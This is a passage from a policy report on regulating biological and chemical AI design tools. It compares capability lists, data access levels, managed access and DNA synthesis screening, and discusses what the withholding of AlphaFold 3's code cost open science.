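Both kinds can be very small. Suppose a generator has 10 million parameters and goes 50 times through 2 million molecules of 50 tokens each, which is 5 billion tokens. Training it takes

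C ≈ 6 × (1 × 10^7) × (5 × 10^9) = 3 × 10^17 FLOP,

about 330,000 times less than 10^23. One A100 chip could do it in about 16 minutes at top speed.

Some newer chemistry models begin as general language models. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, made ether0 by training an open 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral to reason about chemistry problems, and released the weights in 2025. As with TxGemma, most of the compute behind ether0 was used to train the original model.

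### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states. It treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry or research, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The definition applies regardless of where the chemical comes from or how it is made. If a model proposes a poison that nobody has made before, the convention already forbids anyone to produce it as a weapon. It also forbids helping others to do so, and members must make these acts crimes under their own law.

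Controls on precursors, the ingredients used to make dangerous chemicals, also apply whatever tool the buyer used. A seller who must check a buyer's licence or report a suspicious order has the same duty whether the buyer's recipe came from a textbook or a synthesis planner.

These rules do not regulate the model itself. A laboratory that publishes a molecule generator for drug research has a permitted purpose, and the convention does not require it to test the model or find out who downloads it. Enforcement is also narrower than the ban, because declarations and inspections centre on listed chemicals and industrial plants, and precursor controls cover only the substances on their lists. A new compound made in a small laboratory would be just as illegal as a known nerve agent but harder to detect. States can punish someone under the convention once that person's purpose is known, but a check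 before a model's release would have to work without knowing any user's purpose.

### Why only biology got a threshold

The White House never explained why it singled out biological sequence models in 2023, but several reasons are likely. One is Sandbrink's point that an agent that spreads between people could do far more damage than a chemical. Another is that the biological weapons treaty has no inspectorate like the one that enforces the chemical convention, though both treaties define what they ban by its purpose.

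Biological models were also easier to define. A developer knows whether a model was trained mainly on DNA or protein sequences, whereas nearly every general language model is trained on computer code. A lower threshold for models trained on code would have covered ordinary programming assistants, and the general threshold of 10^26 already covered the largest models that might develop hacking abilities. In chemistry, a threshold low enough to cover the small generators would also have covered many student projects.

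Governments that now want to control cyber tools have tended to focus on what the tools do, as the US executive order of June 2026 does. AsiaOne reports that China's draft export controls of October 2026 would ban exports of AI tools that generate malicious software and restrict exports of those that help find flaws.

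## 2024 to 2026: proposals to regulate by capability, data and access

Governments that want to regulate small protein models need an approach that does not depend on size or generality. Researchers and legislators have proposed five: list the dangerous capabilities, combine several warning signs, restrict the most sensitive training data, verify a model's users, or screen orders for the DNA needed to build a model's designs. The United States has made only DNA screening compulsory, and only for researchers who receive federal funding.

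### Lists of capabilities of concern

A capability of concern is a defined ability that would trigger review or safeguards for a model of any size. In May 2025, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed several for biological AI models, concentrating on abilities that could help someone create an agent capable of causing a pandemic in people, or a similar event in animals, plants or the environment. One is the ability to predict or generate more transmissible variants of a pandemic pathogen. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) point out that such capabilities resemble those that most worry scientists and officials after decades of debate over risky biology.

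In December 2025 Pannu asked Congress to make such a list official by giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, the authority to define the capabilities and enough staff to revise them at least every six months. Only the narrow set of biological models that might have a listed capability would need further attention. CAISI would also develop tests for use before a developer builds a model and again before its release, and a bad result would lead to specific precautions. For example, anyone who built a general model for designing working viruses might have to keep its code and weights private. Pannu did not specify who would enforce such a requirement.

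The wording of each entry affects which models it covers. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a report for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a US non-profit, cites two candidate entries from the National Academies: models that can infer from a pathogen's sequence how harmful or transmissible it is, and models that can generate new viruses able to replicate. Read literally, the second entry would cover Evo and Evo 2, because researchers used them to make working bacteriophages, which cannot infect people. Limiting the entry to human viruses would avoid this, but an evaluator would then have to judge whether a design could infect a person, which is much harder to establish.

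Frequent revision would help the list keep up with the technology, but it would make planning harder for developers. Training xTrimoPGLM took 163 days, almost a full six-month cycle, so a developer could start training a model under one list and finish under another.

### Why these capabilities are hard to measure

Far more tests of dangerous ability exist for language models than for biological tools. Rivera says the usual biology benchmarks compare a model's ranking of its outputs with laboratory results, which shows general skill but is hard to translate into risk. Rivera suggests adapting the trials that compare people's performance with and without a chatbot, and wants the government to fund the work.

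Checking a model's answers is also difficult, because the most direct experiments could create a dangerous virus. Evaluators can instead test the model on harmless related viruses, or withhold some existing measurements and have the model predict them. Neither method reliably shows what a model could do beyond what nature has already produced, and public training data may contain the correct answers.

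Someone also has to decide how much ability is too much. Filtering viral proteins out of ESM3's open version lowered its score on them from 0.28 to 0.17, but nobody has shown that 0.17 is safe or that 0.28 is dangerous. More experiments could relate such scores to real help for an attacker, but how much extra pandemic risk to accept in return for faster vaccine research is a political decision. Pannu's proposal would in effect hand much of that decision to CAISI. Rivera thinks CAISI may lack some of the necessary biosecurity expertise and wants other federal departments involved.

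Even a good test would raise many false alarms, because dangerous models are probably rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches nine of them but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag about 50 harmless models, so only 9 of the 59 flagged would be dangerous. That many false alarms would be acceptable if a flag led to a closer look, but not if it automatically stopped publication.

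### Mixed triggers

Executive Order 14110's lower threshold already depended on both training compute and the kind of training data. Rivera argues that compute was the wrong criterion for biology. AlphaFold 3 took 1.38 × 10^23 FLOP to train, above the threshold, while RFdiffusion took 2.14 × 10^20, about 645 times less. Yet RFdiffusion can design proteins that do not exist in nature, while AlphaFold 3 only predicts structures. Rivera adds that among 72 models scored on a public test of predicting the effects of mutations, the tenth best uses only a handful of parameters.

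Rivera would instead base regulation on both what a project is likely to produce and what the finished model can do. CAISI and outside experts would first define the capabilities and set thresholds for them. If a project met a narrow definition of computational pathogen research, the laboratory's institution would have to weigh the risks and benefits before the laboratory received a federal grant. The laboratory would also need a risk-reduction plan that covered cybersecurity, and would have to test the model before release. The Commerce Department could require reports from private developers and have CAISI test their models.

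The early review has a practical advantage over a pure capability test, because a laboratory knows its purpose and data before it has a model. But the review depends on what applicants expect. MegaSyn's developers expected to find medicines, and the developers of a broad protein model might truthfully say they were not doing pathogen research. A rule that required both an expected and a measured capability would therefore miss many general models. A rule that required only one of the two would cover more of them, but CAISI would again need reliable tests.

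The White House has not adopted the idea. Rivera hoped it would add a definition of computational pathogen research to its policy on high-risk biology, but the July 2026 replacement does not regulate most purely computational work.

### Controls on the most sensitive data

A laboratory can train a protein model for about $30,000, but measuring how changes to a virus affect its behaviour takes expensive experiments and skilled staff. This is the main reason for restricting data instead of models. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, trace the proposal to a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers from the conference called for controls to prevent harmful biological uses of AI. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) reports that they endorsed the data framework itself, but the detailed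 framework was published later, in *Science* in February 2026, as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026).

The framework has five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. They are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the numbers do not correspond. Level 0 contains nearly all biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers data on the general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants or people. Level 2 covers properties such as which species a virus can infect, for families that could cause pandemics in animals. Level 3 covers how human viruses spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment. Level 4 covers variants in which such properties are stronger than in any known natural virus.

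Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the lead researcher classify new data before collecting it. A local or regional committee would then check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules and review the most worrying experiments, and researchers could appeal its decisions. The rules would apply to all scientists, whether or not they had federal grants.

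Restrictions would increase with each level. At level 1, the host would log who used the data and limit how much they could download. At level 2, it would also verify their identities. From level 3, it would approve each use, and scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". This is a secure system where they bring their code to the data and take out only results that the host has checked. They could train models inside it, but could not remove the weights of any model trained on highly hazardous data. England's OpenSAFELY already works similarly for health records, though not for large AI training runs.

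Maiwald and colleagues' experiment with ESM-2 supports the framework's basic idea. Restoring the model's lost performance took few resources but required the missing data. If those data had been hard to get, the safeguard would have lasted longer, and the developers could have published the weights with less worry. But the framework applies only to new data, so it would not protect Evo 2, whose developers excluded viral genomes that are already public.

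Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that their levels depend on the assumption that a model needs data about a property to become good at predicting it. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses survive and multiply. If large models can learn the dangerous properties from ordinary sequences, restricting the special measurements will achieve much less. The rules would also need to be similar in every country with major biology laboratories, because data posted in one country are available in the others.

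The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the proposed data access levels would have worked in the first weeks of that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen that causes a significant outbreak. But in the first days, scientists may need to share the data to find out whether an outbreak is significant.

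Congress has considered part of this. Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026) describes a June 2026 Senate bill that would have the Energy Department create a single entry point to biological data, especially data the government manages or funds. Pannu had urged Congress to pass legislation of this kind, with tiers of access to prevent misuse. The Senate bill would not create the independent board or cover every private laboratory.

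### Managed access

Managed access controls who can use the finished model and does not restrict the data. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). Under the framework, the developer assigns a tool to one of four risk levels, ideally with help from biosecurity experts. The level determines who may download the complete model and who may only send it requests through the developer's server.

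| Risk level | Example | Who may have the complete model | Who may use it through a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General protein or genome model that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs new versions of a virus used in gene therapy | The same users, if they have a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
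| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new measurements | The same users, if they have a specific project | The same users, if they have a reason |

A tool's level can rise with new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything known, or usefulness across many organisms. Training compute does not raise it. AlphaFold 3 resembles the level 1 example even though it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, and a far smaller model could be at level 4.

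A user would need a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group to count as identifiable and legitimate. To show a reason for access, they would also have to prove their identity, for example on a video call, and their connection to science, for example with publications. For a specific project, the developer would check the plans and perhaps the grant documents, or contact a colleague who knows about the work. Carter and Butchello want these checks to be flexible because rigid ones favour people at rich, established universities.

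The framework would change common practice more than the word "low" suggests. ESM-2 closely fits the level 2 example, so under the framework people should not be able to download it anonymously, but other researchers have already built at least 58 models on it. A tool's level can also rise after release, for example through laboratory validation. Anyone could download Evo 2 from February 2025, so nobody could recall its weights when researchers reported in September that some of the virus genomes they had designed with the Evo models worked.

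Rivera thinks managed access is the wrong control for today's biological tools. Without an agreed account of the threats, a developer does not know whom to keep out or why, and scientists often need the weights to adapt a model to their own problem. Carter and Butchello reply in part that some servers let users fine-tune a model without downloading it, and that a server can help scientists who lack the skill or computers to run the model themselves. Both reports call for public funding for shared hosting, since most academic laboratories cannot pay for it. The blog post *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) adds that academic promotion rewards open release.

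Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that filtering requests and outputs works poorly in biology because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do. They propose checking users instead, through three tiers of identity checks modelled on anti-money-laundering rules. However, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework is voluntary, so a developer who wants to publish everything can ignore it.

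### Screening orders for DNA

A protein design can do no harm until someone makes the protein, which usually starts with ordering DNA. Under synthesis screening, the DNA maker compares the order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is a real person or institution with a legitimate use for the DNA. Pannu told Congress that more than 30 leading companies had voluntarily promised to screen orders. These companies compete with firms that save money by not screening.

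NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that the standards agency NIST has verified, check their customers and report flagged orders. A violation can make a researcher ineligible for federal funding for up to five years, and can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

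The policy does not bind companies or individuals who pay with private money, and it depends on NIST doing a great deal of work quickly. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, says that Drew Endy of Stanford University called verified screening real progress but was unsure that NIST would get the money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said screening was only one of many tools and also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

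The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would cover private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 January 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States to screen both orders and customers. Commerce would keep the list of sequences of concern, with a fast procedure for adding new ones, and auditors would test companies at random. A court could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company.

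S. 3741 would also give the White House 90 days to assess how well the government oversees biological risks. In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) call this a practical first step towards clearer oversight. Neither S. 3741 nor its House counterpart, H.R. 10197, had become law by 12 November 2026. NTI wanted Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to introduce a new bill.

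### Designs that resemble nothing on the list

Most screening software looks for similarity to known sequences, but a new design can do the same job as a known protein with a quite different sequence. ESM3's new fluorescent protein is a harmless example. Rivera cites a study in which several popular screening programs missed more than 10 per cent of dangerous sequences that AI had redesigned. Updates addressed the problem, but a sufficiently new design may have no known relative.

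Software that predicted what a sequence does would be a better defence. Rivera wants the government to fund research on it, and S. 3741 would have NIST build prototypes. But a model that reliably recognised a new toxin or a more harmful virus could itself have a capability of concern, and its developers would probably need some of the most sensitive data to train it. The government would have to guard the screening model as carefully as the models it helped to control. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a more modest measure, a standard label that would let DNA makers see what an AI-generated sequence should do.

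Customer checks still work when the software does not recognise a sequence, so they matter more as designs become more original. S. 3741 would exempt clearly harmless sequences from these checks. Commerce would have to make sure that a design did not qualify merely because it was unfamiliar.

### One open protein model under all five

Suppose an American university uses a federal grant to train the 7-billion-parameter protein model from the earlier cost example. The training uses 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP and public protein sequences, including viral ones. Nobody has tested the model's designs in a laboratory, and the university wants to publish the weights. A year later, another American institution's laboratory plans to fine-tune a copy on its own new measurements of how a human virus evades immunity.

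| Approach | The general model | The fine-tuned version | Binding US rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability list | Needs a test if its skill with viral proteins might be on the list | Very likely needs a test, and perhaps private weights | None for biological models |
| Mixed trigger | Probably no review, because the project is not pathogen research | Review before funding and tests before release | None since January 2025 |
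| Data controls | No restriction, because the data are already public | Level 3 or 4; training in a secure system, and weights may have to stay there | None |
| Managed access | Level 2; users register to download it | Probably level 4; only users with a specific project can download it | None |
| Synthesis screening | No effect on release; DNA makers check orders for its designs | The same, but software may miss the most original designs | Yes, for buyers with federal life-science funding |

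Only managed access would clearly change how the university publishes the general model, and the change would be small. A capability list might have a much larger effect or none, depending on a test that does not yet exist. If the model failed that test, the university could retrain it without the viral proteins for another $30,000.

The approaches lead to much more similar conclusions about the fine-tuned version. Data controls seem the best fit, because they would take effect before the dangerous model existed, leave the general model open and restrict only the laboratory that produced the sensitive measurements. But they would fail if someone could get similar results from public sequences, and DNA screening would then be the only remaining safeguard against using an open model to make a physical product. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* rightly treats controls on data and on tools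 as complementary. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, likewise treat biological data, AI tools and DNA synthesis as separate parts of a prevention plan.

None of the five proposals has become a US statute. The closest thing to an official capability test is the voluntary federal review of June 2026, which concerns cybersecurity. In other countries, too, the most progress has been on screening. Rivera reported in September 2025 that Britain had issued guidance and New Zealand was considering legislation, but that few governments had any means of enforcement. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign DNA makers want to sell to American customers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work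 to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of DNA and benchtop suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

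## 2024 to 2026: what oversight would cost open science

Most of these proposals would delay or limit the release of some scientific models, and part of the burden would fall on researchers who build on open models. The best evidence of that burden is the release of AlphaFold 3, whose code Google DeepMind withheld for six months in 2024 without any government involvement. Researchers protested, and other groups built open versions.

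### AlphaFold 3 without its code

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs supplied pseudocode, a written outline of the algorithms, but not the program or the weights. Other scientists could use the model only through a free server for non-commercial work, and at first were limited to ten predictions a day. The server accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so outsiders could not test one of the paper's central claims, that the model could handle new drug-like compounds.

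Six days later, Wankowicz, Beltrao and eight colleagues sent the journal an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The ten researchers expected other groups to need months to turn the pseudocode into a working program. More than 1,000 scientists had signed by the end of May, according to *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, a report in the biotechnology magazine GEN.

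*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal weighs many factors, including biosecurity, when authors want to withhold code, and that pseudocode can support reproducibility in such cases. A later editorial added that most research worldwide is privately funded, and that journals should encourage companies to submit their work for peer review. Critics replied that *Nature* was holding companies to a lower standard than universities.

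Biosecurity was a weak reason for withholding AlphaFold 3. GEN reports that John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, told the press that the benefits far outweighed the added risk. According to Data Phoenix's *Google DeepMind has made the code and weights for AlphaFold 3 available*, Google DeepMind also wanted to protect its commercial interests, because Isomorphic uses the model to look for drugs. Once the letter had more than 500 signatures, the developers promised to release the model to academics within six months.

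That promise damaged trust in later security arguments. *Response to NIST Request for Information* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes the reaction within Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 laboratories that develop protein-modelling software. Some members suspected that companies used biosecurity as a pretext for keeping valuable models to themselves. In a small survey, most of the 51 people who answered the question did not find past security justifications for limiting access credible. Respondents were much more divided on whether such limits could ever be justified.

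### How long the restriction lasted

Google DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code on 11 November 2024, 187 days after publication. Researchers had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval to get the weights (Goddard, 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*). The licence still ruled out commercial use, and Drug Discovery Online (2025) reported a year later that the training code was still unavailable. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a study of how AlphaFold 3 behaves on different chips, cites the same terms of use as current in November 2026.

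Companies had an alternative to AlphaFold 3 within about a week of its code release. In a preprint dated 19 November 2024, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024) introduced *Boltz-1*, an open model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that roughly matched AlphaFold 3's accuracy and allowed commercial use. They estimate that AlphaFold 3 needed about four times as much computing to train. Rivera puts AlphaFold 3's training compute at 1.38 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP for Boltz-1. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would therefore have covered AlphaFold 3 but not Boltz-1.

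The Chinese company ByteDance released another copy, Protenix, in January 2025. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), ByteDance claims that its February 2026 version outperforms AlphaFold 3 across a range of tests. The OpenFold Consortium, led by Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, released its own copy, OpenFold3, on 28 October 2025, nearly 18 months after the *Nature* paper. In March 2026 it also published the training data, so anyone can retrain the model from scratch.

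The copies did not fully match AlphaFold 3. Wankowicz told Science News, in *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, that earlier attempts had come close but were "not super precise". *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* places Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, slightly below AlphaFold 3. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* cites a test in which AlphaFold 3 was much better than its rivals at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets.

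Withholding one model therefore gained about six months, even though many skilled groups wanted a replacement and had a published method and public data to work from. A dangerous tool with few legitimate users might attract fewer imitators, and a company that also kept its method secret, as Isomorphic has done with its newer engine, could expect a longer lead. Six months could be useful if defenders used them to improve DNA screening, for example. But if a developer withholds a model and publishes a full description of it, the restriction is unlikely to last.

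### What reviews and delays would cost

The closest thing to a measurement of how much oversight hinders research comes from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which faced much stricter US rules from 2002. *Pathogen Security* describes a study by Dias and colleagues that compared research output before and after the change.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
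|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium (regulated) | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus (regulated) | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Allowing for the rise in the unregulated field, the cost per paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. The rules cannot explain all of this, because funding surged after the attacks of September 2001 and the study did not allow for changes in the kind of research. The yearly number of papers on the regulated organisms also rose sharply, so scientists did not abandon the field. The figures are a reason to be wary of heavy regulation, but they are a poor estimate of what a model review would cost, because pathogen laboratories spend heavily on physical security, which is a small expense for a team that trains models.

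Some reviews are clearly feasible for academic labs. Before releasing Protein Set Transformer, a model of viral genomes, researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison counted how many of the viruses in its training data infect people or other mammals, checked them against official watchlists and consulted independent experts. Curtis and colleagues list four assessments they knew of, covering Protein Set Transformer, Evo, ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, none of which included laboratory tests.

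Running access controls for years may be a heavier burden than a single review. Curtis and colleagues warn that a small academic group without the staff or servers to do this might not release its model at all.

How long a review would delay publication depends mostly on who does it. The AlphaFold 3 form took days, and the wait for the code lasted months. A compulsory review with too few qualified reviewers could also take months, though this is a prediction. Curtis and colleagues would avoid much of the delay by advising researchers while they plan a project.

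### Checking and adapting a model

The loss of reproducibility is easier to demonstrate. Wohlwend and colleagues tested Boltz-1 on 593 structures. At the AlphaFold server's ten predictions a day, running a test of that size once would have taken two months, and the server would have rejected some of the molecules. After AlphaFold 2's open release, by contrast, AlQuraishi's group rebuilt the model, retrained it on restricted sets of structures, and found that it could still predict the rough shape of a common protein feature, the beta sheet, after training only on structures of another kind.

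Scientists also use open models in ways the developers did not plan. One group designed new proteins by running AlphaFold 2 in reverse, which requires access to the model's internals. A server that only accepts a sequence and returns a structure does not provide that access, even if its daily limit is high.

### Small laboratories and other countries

No one has yet measured whether oversight would widen the gap between rich and poor laboratories, but the claim is plausible. A well-known university can prove its credentials and pay for compliance more easily than a new laboratory in a poor country. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, proposes requiring a biosafety certificate for access to high-risk biological AI models. It also identifies under-resourced laboratories as a source of accidents, so the laboratories that most need biosafety training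 would have the most trouble qualifying. However, hosting a model on a server can widen access because users do not have to pay for their own computers and programmers.

There is also little direct evidence that oversight would push work into private companies or other countries. ByteDance, a Chinese company, reproduced a restricted Western model with Protenix, but it was responding to a commercial restriction rather than a law. Wankowicz and colleagues attributed the shift towards companies to the cost of training, which universities increasingly cannot afford. A rule that applied only to federally funded laboratories could add to that shift. Extending the rule to companies would avoid that problem within one country.

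### Vaccines, drugs and virus surveillance

Supporters of open release often cite medical examples, some stronger than others. SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine built on a computer-designed protein, was approved in South Korea and the United Kingdom and outperformed AstraZeneca's vaccine in clinical trials. It shows the value of protein design, but it was designed before today's open AI models existed.

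EVEScape predicts how a virus may mutate to escape immunity, faster and more cheaply than laboratory experiments can. Curtis and colleagues think it might have identified some coronavirus variants ahead of time, though that result comes from looking back at a pandemic whose course was already known. Predicting immune escape is also a capability that biosecurity researchers want to control, so even a narrow rule might delay this kind of viral surveillance.

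Drug companies are the best evidence that firms depend on open models. Only about 2 per cent of the public protein structures used to train AlphaFold 3 and OpenFold3 include a drug-like molecule, according to Science News, whereas drug companies hold thousands privately. Five companies are each training OpenFold3 on their own data and combining the results without sharing the structures. They could not do this with AlphaFold 3, whose terms exclude them. No approved drug has come from the project, and Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, calls the model "a starting point".

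Open models also help defenders. Curtis and colleagues suggest using structure predictors to check whether a newly designed protein would attach to the same targets in the body as a known toxin. DNA makers could then catch designs that do not resemble any sequence on a list.

### The protein designers' own commitments

Researchers had already proposed an alternative to regulation. In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety, and in March 2024 its participants and others published the Responsible AI x Biodesign statement, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024). According to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries had signed it at launch. By April 2025 it had 186 signatories.

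The scientists made ten commitments. They would buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, help to improve screening, report worrying research and meet regularly to review risks. They would also evaluate their own software, deal with any "meaningful" risk before release, and limit the release of any tool whose risks they could not deal with. The statement favours openness and warns against exaggerating risks as an excuse for secrecy. Each scientist decides how to carry out the commitments, and nobody enforces them. *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, a newsletter article, fairly described the commitments as containing many principles but few concrete actions.

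Some signatories have done what they promised. Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute and Neil Thomas of EvolutionaryScale signed, and their organisations filtered the training data for Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, respectively. In January 2025, Rosetta Commons helped run a workshop on putting the commitments into practice. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rosetta Commons, 2025) sets out the workshop's recommendations on DNA screening and on weighing risks and benefits.

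There is little evidence about the other signatories. When Curtis and colleagues asked Rosetta Commons members how they had evaluated biosecurity in their work, some described checking individual proteins, but nobody described assessing a model. The survey had only about 54 respondents and was not aimed at developers. In October 2025, *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) collected between 10 and 20 public statements from developers, as examples rather than a full count. Epoch AI's survey found very few safeguards in biological models but did not separate signatories from non-signatories.

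The commitments require a safeguard only where the developer finds a meaningful risk, so a release without one does not necessarily break them. AlQuraishi and two Boltz-1 researchers signed the statement and then published open versions of AlphaFold 3. The Institute for Protein Design, whose director David Baker also signed, released the weights and training code of a new design tool in December 2025 (*RFdiffusion3 now available*, 2025). All of these releases could be consistent with the commitments if the developers looked for risks first. Compliance would be much easier to check if signatories had to publish a short account of what they looked for and found.

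### Ways to lower the cost

Much of the burden on open science depends on how many models a rule covers, and the two sides are closer on this than the AlphaFold 3 dispute suggests. *AI and biosecurity* argues for mandatory oversight, but below its high compute threshold it would at first cover only models trained on especially sensitive data that are not widely available. Curtis and colleagues, who worry about the burden, also want evaluations for only the few models most likely to give an organism dangerous characteristics. They call trying to evaluate every model impractical and unnecessary.

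They also want the government to provide standard tests and expert advice, and funders to favour applicants who use them. Someone outside the laboratory should pay for any access controls an academic model needs. This would remove much of the disadvantage for small laboratories, if the service also accepted applicants without a grant.

Medical research offers a precedent for limiting access without stopping the work. Scientists analyse patient records from England inside OpenSAFELY without taking copies away, and the drug companies in the OpenFold3 project train a shared model on data they keep private. Both arrangements protect data, so they suit the proposed controls on sensitive virus measurements. They are less helpful to a scientist who needs to examine the internal workings of a finished model.

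### How many models would a narrow rule affect?

The Global Risk Index rated 13 of 57 tools Red, or 23 per cent. If the same share of its 367 shortlisted tools deserved that rating, there would be about 84 such tools among the roughly 1,100 in its catalogue. The 57 were not a random sample, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

Suppose that every developer spends one hour on a form, and that each tool selected for a full assessment then takes 200 hours of expert work. Both figures are guesses, meant only to show the scale. With a working year of 1,700 hours, going through the whole catalogue once would take:

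| Tools that get a full assessment | Number | Share of all tools | Staff needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those already rated Red | 13 | 1% | 2 |
| Estimated Red tools on the shortlist | 84 | 8% | 11 |
| The whole shortlist | 367 | 33% | 44 |
| Every tool | 1,100 | 100% | 130 |

At $150 an hour, the work in the second row would cost about $2.7 million, which a national research funder could afford. Each full assessment would cost $30,000, as much as the computing for the 7-billion-parameter protein model in the earlier examples. Paying for it would double a small laboratory's costs, which is a strong reason for funders to pay instead.

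A general rule against open release would affect far more scientists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that 47 of the 57 tools (82.5 per cent) had at least one open-source component. Only eight were both rated Red and fully open.

Counting the restricted tools can understate the disruption to research, because restricting one popular base model such as ESM-2 could affect dozens of projects. A regulator should therefore count the projects that depend on a model before limiting access to it. It should also expect the restriction to achieve little if an equally capable copy is already public.
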